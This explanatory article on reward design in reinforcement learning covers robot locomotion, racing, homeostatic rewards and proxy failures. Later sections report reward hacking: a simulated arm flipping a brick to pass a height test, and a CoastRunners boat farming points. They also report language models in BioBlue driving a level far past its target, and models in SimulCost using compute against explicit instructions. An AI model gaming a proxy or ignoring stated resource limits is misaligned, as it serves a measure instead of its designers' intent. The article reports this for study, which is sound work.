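All three groups reached similar returns. Rewarding changes led to slightly faster learning and a slightly higher return, but the clearest difference was in the variance between runs, which was 0.95 with rewards for changes, 1.91 with target-state rewards and 2.03 with the basic reward alone. The gain in speed was probably small because the basic reward was already dense, so the robots didn't have to search for it. The shaping terms also improved the gait. Robots without them ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns.

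Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With target-state rewards, high weights made the robots sacrifice speed control for posture. The reward for staying upright impaired performance the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Performance changed much less when the robots were rewarded for changes. Even at the normal weights, robots with target-state rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 meters, almost exactly the specified height, while those rewarded for changes averaged 0.639 meters.

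The experiment departed from the theorem in one respect. Training was unstable with the discounted form, so Jeon and colleagues used γ = 1 in the shaping terms and kept γ = 0.99 for the return. The effect of this follows from rewriting the undiscounted change:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets can't change the best policy. The rest is a target-state reward at 1% of the term's weight. The three terms had weights of 5, 2 and 1 when they rewarded target states, and 1 each when they rewarded changes. The robots rewarded for changes were therefore still receiving target-state rewards, but with weights of only 0.01. Even at ten times the normal setting, these weights were only 0.1, which helps explain why the robots tolerated such large differences in tuning.

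## Experiments that compare the two forms on one task

Jeon and colleagues changed how their humanoid earned its posture rewards but kept its main reward the same. Other researchers have changed the main reward, training the same robot with the same algorithm and rewarding it either for being at a target or for moving toward it. They then compared the results using a measure other than the reward, such as the highest stairs the robot could climb or its lap time.

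### Three rewards for crossing difficult ground

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation to cross stairs, slopes, gaps and pits. Their baseline was velocity tracking, the usual reward for walking robots, which is highest when the robot matches a commanded speed and turning rate. It rewards movement in a given direction but also sets a target speed, so going too fast lowers the reward as much as going too slowly.

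The other two rewards depend on the robot's distance from a target position. In the version that Rudin and colleagues proposed, the robot earns a reward only near the end of the episode:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T_r} \cdot \dfrac{1}{1 + \lVert x_t - x^* \rVert^2} & \text{if } t > T - T_r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's position, $x^*$ is the target, $T$ is the length of the episode and $T_r$ is the length of the window in which the robot can earn the reward. Episodes lasted 6 seconds, with a window of 1 second. Rudin and colleagues also trained a robot with $T_r = T$, so that throughout the episode it earned a reward for being near the target. All the robots received the same penalties for high torques, collisions, abrupt actions and hard footfalls.

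The table gives the most difficult version of each terrain that each robot could cross in at least 95% of attempts.

| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Near the target at every moment | At the target in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (height of a step) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope (angle) | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps (height) | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles (length) | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
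| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The scoring favored the velocity-tracking robot, which passed if it walked more than 4 meters, even if it crashed afterwards. The others had to finish within half a meter of a target 5 meters away without crashing. However, the velocity-tracking robot had to follow a constant command of 1 meter per second. An operator could have varied the command at the edge of a gap, but would then have needed to know how the robot should jump.

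### Why a free choice of path helped

To jump a wide gap, the robot has to speed up, leap, and slow down after landing. Velocity tracking lowers the reward for each of these changes in speed and for stopping to find a foothold.

A reward for being near the target at every moment allows changes of speed, but it also favors arriving as early as possible. Suppose a robot walks straight to a target 5 meters away at a steady speed and then stands there. Without discounting, it earns 76% of the maximum reward if it arrives after 2 seconds and 40% if it arrives after 5. With the one-second window, it earns the full reward in both cases. Under the continuous reward, every careful step or detour therefore reduces what the robot earns. Rudin and colleagues didn't try the policy trained with the continuous reward on the real robot, because its aggressive movements could have damaged the machine.

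The window also makes the penalties easier to balance. A velocity-tracking robot has to trade accurate tracking against low torques and soft footfalls throughout the episode. A robot that only has to arrive by the fifth second can use any spare time to walk gently without losing its main reward. On flat ground at low speeds, both robots trained on position used less energy, measured by squared torque per meter, than the velocity-tracking robot. At high speeds, all three used similar amounts.

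On the real ANYmal, the policy with the one-second window climbed stairs, jumped a 0.6-meter gap and got onto a 0.55-meter-high box. These obstacles were smaller than the hardest ones in simulation, and the robot needed a motion-capture system to track its position for the box.

### The costs of a reward at the end

The target-state reward that did best in Rudin and colleagues' comparison is zero for the first 5 seconds, so the robot has little to learn from early in training. To get training started, they added a temporary directional reward, the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction to the target. They removed it once the target-state reward had reached half its maximum.

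Training was also less stable, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail. The algorithm has to estimate future returns, which is harder when the whole task reward comes at the end and depends on the robot not having crashed. To reduce the instability, Rudin and colleagues collected twice as much experience from each robot before every update and shortened episodes from 20 seconds to 6.

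The reward window has to be long enough that the robot must stop and stand. If it is too short, the robot learns to lunge or lean toward the target at the last moment, which earns the reward in simulation but would make a real robot fall. Discounting also made later penalties for walking count for less, so the robot learned to wait and then sprint. Rudin and colleagues countered this with a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 meters per second while more than half a meter from the target.

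In each training run, the robot still learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body, and it turned around instead of walking backward.

Chamorro, Klemm and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of window in *Reinforcement Learning for Blind Stair Climbing with Legged and Wheeled-Legged Robots*, but extended it to 2 seconds. They kept both the temporary direction reward and the penalty for stalling. One of their robots, Ascento, balances on two legs with wheels instead of feet. It learned to drive toward a step, slow down on reaching it, lift one leg at a time and then speed up again. They report that they couldn't get this behavior from velocity tracking.

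Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, trained the ANYmal robot to get past obstacles that its sensors had missed. After bumping into one, the robot had to back away and step sideways, and a reward for steady approach would have discouraged this. Near the end of the episode, the robot earned one reward for being roughly in the right area, a larger one for being very close to the target, and another for standing still there. It reached the target in more than 80% of trials even when it couldn't perceive any of the obstacles. Jin and colleagues varied what the robot could sense but not its reward, so they did not measure how much the timing of these rewards contributed.

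Some designers keep a directional reward alongside the windowed arrival reward. In *Motion Priors Reimagined*, Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2025) considered the arrival reward too sparse to guide a robot around high obstacles, so they added a reward for velocity toward the goal, capped at a commanded speed.

Position rewards can also be hard to use on a robot that can't estimate its position. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) kept velocity tracking because its robot has no odometry, a running estimate of how far it has traveled. Chamorro and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the reward from the exact position in simulation while letting the robot observe only the direction to the goal, which a person could supply by remote control on the real robot.

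### Climbing onto a platform

*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of rewards on one task. A humanoid robot had to use its arms, torso and legs to climb onto a platform 0.55 to 0.85 meters high. The tallest platforms were higher than the length of the robot's legs. Strong penalties discouraged hard impacts.

The robot got stuck at the platform's edge when it was rewarded for tracking a velocity. A reward for success alone also failed, even with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, because the robot was too unlikely to find the right sequence of movements by chance. A reward at every step for being near the goal favored getting there fast, which conflicted with the penalties for impacts. After Wang and colleagues cut those penalties to a tenth, the robot reached the top by flinging its whole body upward, too violently for a real machine.

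Two directional rewards led the robot to move back and forth at the edge. One rewarded gains in height and forward position without penalizing losses, so the robot could collect it repeatedly, as in the corridor. The other was the cosine reward that Rudin and colleagues had used temporarily. It is negative when the robot retreats, but it ignores speed. A robot that backs away quickly over 5 time steps and returns slowly over 20 loses 5 and earns 20. Signed progress in meters would sum to zero over the same loop.

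The robot learned to climb when Wang and colleagues compared its position with the best it had reached so far in the episode:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_t > \max(x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They applied this rule separately to the height of the lower body and the forward position of the center of mass, until the robot reached the goal. The robot succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 simulated trials. The real robot climbed platforms up to 0.8 meters high.

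The size of an improvement doesn't affect the reward, so the robot gains nothing by rushing and could creep forward by a tiny amount at every step without a penalty. Pausing lowers the reward, but not enough to prevent a useful pause. The real robot stopped its torso near the edge while it lifted its leading leg and placed it on the platform. Wang and colleagues also used a target-state reward that applied only in the last second of the episode, when a robot that had reached its goal earned a reward for ending in the right posture for its next movement.

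They didn't test a reward for position given only in the last second of the episode, which worked best for Rudin and colleagues, so the two successful designs have not been compared on this task. Both designs let the robot choose its own speed, unlike velocity tracking and a continuous reward for being near the target.

A continuous reward for nearness can work well when the robot has no reason to take a detour or stop on the way. Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025), in *No More Marching*, trained a humanoid to move to a nearby spot and face a given direction. Controllers trained on velocity tracking tend to march through such short moves. Dugar and colleagues imagined a set of points fixed around the robot and a matching set around the target pose, and rewarded the robot for bringing the two sets together. If d is the distance to the target and θ is the heading error, the mean squared distance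 between matching points is

$$d^2 + 2I(1 - \cos\theta)$$

where I is the mean squared distance of the points from their center. If every point is half a meter from the center, facing the wrong way counts as much as being 1 meter away. Dugar and colleagues had found separate rewards for position and heading difficult to balance, because the robot would often deal with one error before the other. With the combined distance, it turned as it walked. In simulation, its movements were more efficient than those of controllers based on velocity tracking.

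### Visiting several goals in a row

Standing still at the target is good if the task ends there, but it wastes time if the robot has somewhere else to go. *Prepare to Turn* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to visit goals in order. Each goal was a position and a heading, which the robot normally had to match to within 10 centimeters and 5 degrees.

One group of robots learned to reach a single goal and stay there, using a reward with a window at the end of the episode. In the tests, You and colleagues gave them a new goal whenever they reached the current one. A second group earned signed progress and a one-time credit for each goal. On each step, their reward was

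$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{e_t - e_{t+1}}{3\text{ m}} + \text{number of goals just reached}\right)$$

where N is the number of goals and e measures the error in position and heading relative to the current goal. The heading error counts mainly when the robot is close.

A third group received lasting credit. These robots earned reward at the following rate per second, where k is the number of goals already reached and σ sets how quickly the second term falls with distance:

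$$\frac{1}{N}\left(k + \frac{1}{1 + (e/\sigma)^2}\right)$$

This is a target-state reward in which the state includes the robot's record of completed goals. With five goals, reaching any of them one second sooner adds about 0.2 to the total reward. In both the second and third groups, the reward rate rose to 1 per second once the robot had reached every goal.

The table shows the results for five goals, averaged over three training runs. The times include each failed attempt as 24 seconds, the time limit.

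| Reward | Sees the next goal | Time | Falls | Speed at each goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal and stay | No | 9.22 s | 0.63% | 0.09 m/s |
| Signed progress and one-time credit | Yes | 6.69 s | 3.47% | 2.10 m/s |
| Lasting credit | Yes | 6.65 s | 0.49% | 1.33 m/s |
| Lasting credit | No | 10.07 s | 0.76% | 0.72 m/s |

Robots trained to reach a goal and stay there slowed almost to a stop at every goal. But the reward doesn't explain all of the difference in time, because these robots also couldn't see the next goal. When You and colleagues hid the next goal from robots with lasting credit, those robots were even slower.

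The second and third rows of the table give a fairer comparison of rewards, since both groups of robots could see the next goal. Their times were almost equal when failures were included. Excluding failures, the robots rewarded for signed progress crossed the goals in about 6.1 seconds, compared with 6.6 for those with lasting credit. The robots rewarded for signed progress also fell about seven times as often, but their fall rates varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.41 percentage points, so the size of the difference in fall rates is uncertain.

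You et al. suggest that with signed progress, a robot earns less reward when it slows down before a turn, because it reduces its current error more slowly. The lasting-credit reward changes little with distance when the robot is already close to the goal, so slowing down there reduces the reward less. A robot that falls also stops earning lasting credit for the goals it has already reached, whereas with signed progress it keeps everything it earned for them.

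Velocity tracking did worst, with the robots taking 13.3 seconds and falling in 14.8% of runs. You et al. wrote a rule that turned the current and next goals into speed and turning commands, slowing the robot before sharp turns. The result depends on this rule as well as the reward, and a better rule might have done much better.

The definition of arrival mattered too. When You and colleagues removed the heading requirement and allowed the robot to pass within half a meter of each goal, newly trained robots cut corners and started turning early. On four test courses, this reduced their times by 14 to 21%.

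### Racing along a known track

On a racetrack, the designer knows the route, so progress is easy to measure. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan, 2021), an early comparison, used a simulated car about a tenth of normal size. Every agent earned 1 for completing a lap and −1 for crashing. Some also earned a reward for progress along a reference line, or for velocity along it minus a small penalty for straying. The reference line was either the center of the track or a racing line that minimizes steering.

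The table shows the results of 1,000 laps per agent with obstacles placed at random.

| Added reward | Average lap time | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress along the center line | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress along the racing line | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Velocity along the center line | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Velocity along the racing line | 8.8 s | 94.3% |

The reward for finishing worked on its own because a conventional controller already followed the racing line, and the agent only adjusted the steering to avoid obstacles. The agent could therefore complete laps early in training, which made the reward less sparse than it looks. But this reward did little to encourage speed, and every directional reward produced faster laps.

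Evans and colleagues suggest that the velocity reward worked better than the progress reward because it also indicates where the car is heading. The difference in weights could also explain the result, since the two rewards measure nearly the same thing. An agent could earn only 0.5 from progress over a whole lap, while 25 steps at full speed earned 1 under the velocity reward, as much as finishing. The experiment therefore changed how much speed counted as well as how it was measured.

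*Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a later benchmark, removed the conventional controller, so the agents had to control both speed and steering. Agents rewarded for progress completed about 50% of a lap on average before crashing, those rewarded for velocity along the track about 70%, and those rewarded for choosing the same actions as a conventional planner about 90%. However, that planner was faster than the agents trained to imitate it on all four test tracks.

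### Planning with subgoals

In symbolic planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that makes a list of conditions true, such as having each package at its destination. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues compared nine training methods on problems from a planning competition (*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Symposium on Combinatorial Search, 2026). They trained agents in nine domains, including stacking blocks and transporting goods, and counted how many of the training problems each agent could solve.

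| Reward | Problems solved, all domains | Blocks | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subgoals met at the end | 40.4% | 62.9% | 71.4% |
| Signed change in subgoals met | 39.5% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Increase over the best number so far | 32.6% | 50.5% | 30.7% |
| Final reward plus a potential | 41.6% | 70.2% | 72.7% |

The first two rewards gave similar results, which is unsurprising because the sum of undiscounted signed changes depends only on where the agent starts and ends. The final reward is also more informative than a yes/no test, because an agent that meets four of five subgoals earns more than an agent that meets one. Adding a potential based on a planner's estimate of the remaining cost solved slightly more problems but often led to much longer plans.

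The reward for beating the previous best, which worked well for climbing, did worst of these four. Shuhailo and colleagues attribute this to its emphasis on meeting individual subgoals over solving the whole problem. In planning, an agent often has to undo one subgoal to reach another, for example by unstacking a block that is already in place, and this reward gives it no guidance while it does so. The climbing robot seldom had to give up height, and it also received a penalty for every step without improvement.

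## Quantities to increase without limit and quantities to hold at a level

A faster lap is better at any speed a racing car can reach, so a designer can give an open-ended reward for speed. People in a heated room want more warmth only up to a point, so a reward for temperature needs a set-point, a level at which the quantity should stay. The reward should be lower when the room is either colder or warmer than that level.

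### A room at 18, 21 and 35 °C

Suppose an agent controls a heater and the occupants want 21 °C. One designer sets the reward equal to the temperature T. Another uses −|T − 21|, the negative of the distance from the target temperature.

| Temperature | Reward for warmth | Set-point penalty | Gain from one more degree: warmth | Gain from one more degree: set-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 18 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
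| 21 °C | 21 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 35 °C | 35 | −14 | 1 | −1 |

At 18 °C, both rewards favor heating by the same amount. At 35 °C, the reward for warmth reaches its highest value in the table, though the occupants would like this temperature least. A designer could easily miss the mistake. If the heater is too weak to bring the room above 20 °C in winter, both rewards lead to the same policy. The difference appears only in spring or after someone installs a bigger heater.

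An open-ended reward matches what the designer wants if they would still want more of the rewarded quantity at the highest value the agent can reach. The bioreactor in Sutton and Barto's textbook meets this condition as long as somebody can use everything it makes. Profit often meets it too, but only alongside limits on how the agent earns it. *InferenceBench* (2026) combines an open-ended aim with a limit of this kind. AI agents try to make a language model run as fast as possible, and a run fails if the model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions drops below 95% of its original level.

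### Reward as movement toward a set-point

Animals have to keep quantities such as body temperature and blood glucose within narrow ranges, which biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward function. They describe the body by N quantities $h_1, \dots, h_N$, each with a set-point $h_i^*$, and define the animal's "drive" as its distance from the set-points:

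$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert h_i^* - h_{i,t} \rvert^{\,n}}$$

The numbers m and n control how strongly large deviations count. The reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With one quantity and m = n = 1, the drive in the heated room is |T − 21|. Warming the room from 18 to 19 °C earns 1, and warming it from 21 to 22 °C earns −1. Starting at 18 °C, a burst of heat that adds 3 degrees earns 3, one that adds 6 earns 0, and one that adds 17 earns −11. The reward is directional in form because it depends on the change in drive, so a room that stays at 35 °C earns 0 per step, the same as a room that stays at 21 °C. But it also has a target, since the rewarded direction reverses at the set-point.

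Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with a discount factor below 1, maximizing this reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of deviations. If the quantities end at their set-points, the return is

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\big[D(H_1) + \gamma D(H_2) + \gamma^2 D(H_3) + \dots\big]$$

The first term is fixed, so the agent can raise its return only by shrinking or delaying the bracketed deviations. Without a discount, the bracketed terms drop out, and every route to the set-point earns the same, as in the corridor. With γ = 0.9 and one degree per step, heating the room from 18 °C straight to 21 °C earns 2.7, while overshooting to 35 °C and cooling back to 21 °C earns −1.6.

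The reward formula must not include the discount factor. If the reward were D(H_t) − γD(H_{t+1}), as in potential-based shaping, the return would be D(H₀) on every route that ends at the set-point. Because the reduction in drive is the true reward here, the agent would have nothing left to optimize.

Unlike a simple thermostat, a learning agent can also act before the error appears. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modeled, injections of alcohol lowered animals' body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. The animals had learned to warm up at a cue that preceded the injection. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response. A heating agent with this reward could likewise start the heater before a cold night.

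Adding an open-ended term to the reward moves the effective set-point. Keramati and Gutkin modeled overeating by adding a bonus b for very tasty food to the reward for reducing drive. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set-point and each portion raises the level by K, the bonus raises the effective set-point by b/(2K). Similarly, a bonus of 4 for each one-degree burst of heat would make an agent with a set-point of 21 °C aim for 23 °C.

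*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later applied the theory to diet. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applied it to pairs of agents, in which an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until its partner feeds it.

### Language models with levels to hold

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models hold quantities at set-points when rewarded for doing so. They ran each of two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ten trials of 100 steps on every task. At each step, the model received the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with how much to consume.

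In the simplest task, each model had to hold one level near a target while random changes of −5 to +3 shifted it. The model earned a reward of 1 for each unit consumed. At every step where the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 for each unit of deviation. Both models mostly succeeded.

The second task had two independent levels, A and B, each with a target of 100. Each model received separate rewards for A and B, but no total. Both models often behaved sensibly at first, then drove one level far past its target. The table shows B in GPT-4o mini's most extreme published run.

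| Step | Units of B consumed | B's distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

Meanwhile, the model kept A close to its target. At step 99, it earned 325 for consuming B, but the penalty for excess was more than 100,000. In another run, it controlled both levels for 41 steps before B began to climb, ending 227 above target. One of Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures was milder. It only ever consumed 0 or 7 units and left B about 15 above target.

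In a third task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two growing totals, A and B. The reward for each total was logarithmic, so each further unit earned less, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into A from step 11 and finished with 1,076 in A and 154 in B. On the last step, its 10 units earned 0.9 in A but would have earned 6.3 in B, and the imbalance penalty was 460. The logarithmic rewards for the whole run came to 254, while an even final split would have earned about 337.

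The models did better when they were told explicitly that balancing was beneficial. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku then mostly succeeded. GPT-4o mini still abandoned one of the totals in at least one run with the hint.

The written rewards favored the behavior the researchers wanted, so these are not specification failures. The models received the rewards as text and were not trained on them, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from a set-point reward. It does show that a language model may not behave in a bounded way even when it is given a bounded goal and accurate feedback.

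It is unclear how often this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose annotated individual runs by hand and gave no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a forum post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averages hide the failures because they start at different steps and affect A in some runs and B in others. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Both models date from 2024, so the results are also weak evidence about current models.

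Pihlakas also changed the name for the behavior from "utility monster" to "runaway optimiser" after a reader of the post objected to the first term, which normally means someone who gets more benefit than anyone else from each unit of a resource. Even the new name may suggest more purpose than the runs show. In the most extreme run, consumption rose through 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, which looks like a model continuing a number sequence. In a fourth task, about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini also repeated itself, but it harvested too little. It repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 even when the stock was full and it could have taken 5 at every step.

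Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider this kind of self-imitation as one explanation. Other possible explanations are a default toward maximizing and training that adds rewards linearly, which can make it optimal to pursue one reward and neglect the rest. The success at holding a single quantity at a level counts against a general default toward maximizing. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favors the repetition hypothesis but leaves open why the runaway behavior occurs only with several objectives. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, study the broader tendency of agents to depart from their original objective over time.

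Language-model agents can also stop short of a target. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect or complete a specified number of valid items. On one type of task, standard agents never finished, while agents with a program that tracked the remaining work succeeded 25 to 50% of the time.

### Caps, diminishing returns and several needs

A set-point is one of several ways to limit an open-ended reward, and the simplest is a cap. If the heating agent's reward is T up to 21 °C and 21 above that, the agent neither gains nor loses by heating further, so a room at 35 °C scores as well as one at 21 °C. A cap suits quantities whose surplus is harmless, such as spare parts in a large warehouse. For temperature, the reward also needs a penalty for fuel use or some other reason for the agent to stop heating.

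Designers can also cap what agents may take. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) had language-model agents request shares of a common resource. When agents using GPT-4.1 Mini had the aim of maximizing total welfare, efficiency averaged 0.83 without a cap, 0.90 with a visible cap and 0.96 with a hidden one. Congestion pricing did about as well as the hidden cap, at 0.97. A visible cap can become a target, but this was uncommon. With the same aim, agents with lower needs requested exactly the cap in 16 of 256 decisions when they could see it, and in 2 of 256 when they couldn't. The efficiency comparison was exploratory, and the caps limited requests, not rewards.

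With diminishing returns, each extra unit adds less reward than the last, but always adds some. A reward of ln T still rises at 35 °C, so the agent stops heating only when another term outweighs the gain. If each degree costs 1/21 in fuel, the best temperature is 21 °C, but if the price of fuel halves, it becomes 42 °C. Diminishing returns therefore suit quantities that the designer wants to trade against others, such as money or output. They are a poor substitute for a set-point when the right level doesn't depend on prices.

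Giving an agent several needs can keep it from pursuing any one of them to excess, because pursuing one takes time away from the others. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes an agent on a grid with several resources. If the agent stays where one resource is plentiful, its internal level of that resource approaches the set-point while its levels of the others fall.

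The drive formula can make the most urgent need count for more. With n = 4 and m = 2, reducing thirst from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 3 if the agent isn't hungry, but only 0.3 if its hunger is at 5. This is useful if the agent can find food, but otherwise its hunger reduces the reward for meeting every other need, as happens when scores are multiplied together. Adding squared deviations avoids this problem because the reward for relieving thirst then doesn't depend on hunger.

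Pihlakas and colleagues argue that several bounded objectives make an AI system safer, because each has an optimal range and the agent gains less from extremes. The argument is sound for an agent that maximizes the combined reward, but it may not hold for agents that don't. In their own experiments, the models could hold one quantity at a set level but failed when there were two.

### Wrong set-points and endless checking

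A set-point can be wrong. If someone enters 15 °C instead of 21 °C, the agent will cool a room that is already too cold at 18 °C, whereas a reward for warmth would lead it to heat the room. A designer who knows that the present level is too low, but not what the right level is, has good reason to use a directional reward for a while and watch the result.

A correct set-point can also go out of date, for example when the occupants go to bed or a baby arrives. The designer can include the target's current value in the state and let people adjust it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes giving AI agents an inner loop that steers them back toward the goal and an outer loop that revises the goal when those corrections keep failing. It calls such revision a significant open engineering problem.

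Revising a set-point automatically also has risks. An agent free to choose its set-point could choose the current temperature and do nothing. A set-point that follows experience can also creep upward, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that such adaptation might explain drug tolerance and addiction.

Another objection is that a bounded target doesn't limit the effort an agent spends on making sure it has reached the target. The thermometer might be faulty, so the heating agent can never be certain that the room is at 21 °C. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the room is 5 degrees off, which gives an expected penalty of 0.05 per step, and that each further check and repair halves that chance. If checking carries no penalty, another check always raises the expected reward, so the agent never has a reason to stop. A wider tolerance doesn't help, because the agent can still increase the probability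 that the temperature is within it.

The usual reply is to penalize effort. If each check subtracts 0.01 per step from the reward, only the first two checks increase the net reward. This small penalty is enough to stop the agent because the set-point limits the gain from perfect certainty to 0.05 per step. Under an open-ended reward, the possible gain may outweigh almost any penalty.

But the penalty has to cover every resource the agent uses. If it covers only the agent's own work, the agent can avoid it by starting another program to do the checking. Similarly, the agent's other needs limit the checking only if they include the resources the checking uses.

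Language models sometimes use more compute than a task needs. *SimulCost* (2026) asked models to choose settings for physics simulations. Experts who read the transcripts found cases where a model already had a good enough result but kept looking for the best one, despite explicit instructions that every attempt added to the compute used. In other cases, models chose far finer resolutions than they needed, or stopped too early and missed a solution that used less compute.

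## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Holding a quantity at a set-point is useful only if the designer chose the right quantity. An agent rewarded for keeping a thermometer at 21 °C can heat the room, or it can blow warm air at the thermometer and leave the room cold. The reading is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the occupants want. A reward can also leave out something the designer cares about, or work in every case the designer tested and fail in a new one.

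### A brick turned upside down

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the task, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack. The researchers added smaller rewards for partial success. On each step, the arm could earn 0.125 if its fingers were around the brick and 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. They assumed the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

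In one version, the program mistakenly measured the brick's height at its underside. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the underside without lifting the brick. The blog post by Krakovna and colleagues popularized this case but implied that the reward grew with height. One of them corrected this in a comment, explaining that the arm earned a fixed amount once the underside was above 3 cm. A reader had pointed out that a reward that grew with height would have favored putting the brick upside down on top of the other one. With the fixed amount, flipping the brick on the table earned just as much and was easier.

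The reward for grasping caused two other failures. In some runs the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In others it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward.

### Missing attributes and unforeseen cases

An agent has no incentive to pursue anything its reward leaves out. How much harm this does depends on what the agent can gain by giving that thing up. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward function gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, the robot gains nothing by cleaning the kitchen, but it also can't raise its reward by switching to a worse set of rooms. If the function rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1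 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

Ignoring differences in importance can have the same effect. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the reward is 1 for each. The robot scores higher by cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, than by cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same reward would never give a worse set of rooms a higher score. As a rough rule, it is safe to leave things out of the reward if together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

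Cases the designer didn't foresee are harder to find by testing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Alice expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function has no useful value for lava. Two reward functions that agree about dirt, grass and the target produce the same behavior on all of her test maps, even if one gives lava −100 and the other gives it 0, so her tests can't distinguish them.

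### How each form of reward goes wrong

A target-state reward depends on a test for success, and the agent looks for the easiest state that passes. If the designer forgets a criterion, the test will accept states the designer didn't want. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better test for the bricks would also require the top face to be above the underside, and the underside to line up with the top of the other brick. The reward also tends to ignore how the agent reaches the target state, because it covers only the end of the task. But once the agent passes the test, it gains nothing by pushing the measurement further, which limits how much a bad proxy can distort its behavior.

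An open-ended reward has no such limit, so it favors ever higher values of the proxy, including values far outside the range where the designer saw the proxy rise with the goal. In CoastRunners, for example, a higher score stopped meaning a better race once the boat could collect points in a lagoon. A progress reward has a target, but at every step it relies on a measure of distance, which is itself a proxy for the work remaining. The robot behind the wall lost reward for a necessary detour because its reward measured straight-line distance.

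Neither form of reward keeps the robot out of Alice's lava. A discounted arrival reward is worth more if the robot saves time by crossing the lava, and a progress reward is positive for each step across it that brings the robot closer to the target.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under another. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

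$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ is what the designer wants, moving from π to π′ improves the score but makes the outcome worse. The table extends one of the paper's examples and adds numbers.

| Policy | True return | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Proxy P is hackable because switching from B to C raises it from 1 to 2 while the true return falls from 2 to 1. A is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that finds the optimal policy does no harm, but an agent that is still learning might get worse before it finds A. Proxy Q is unhackable on these three policies. It assigns B and C the same value, but it never assigns a worse policy a higher value than a better one.

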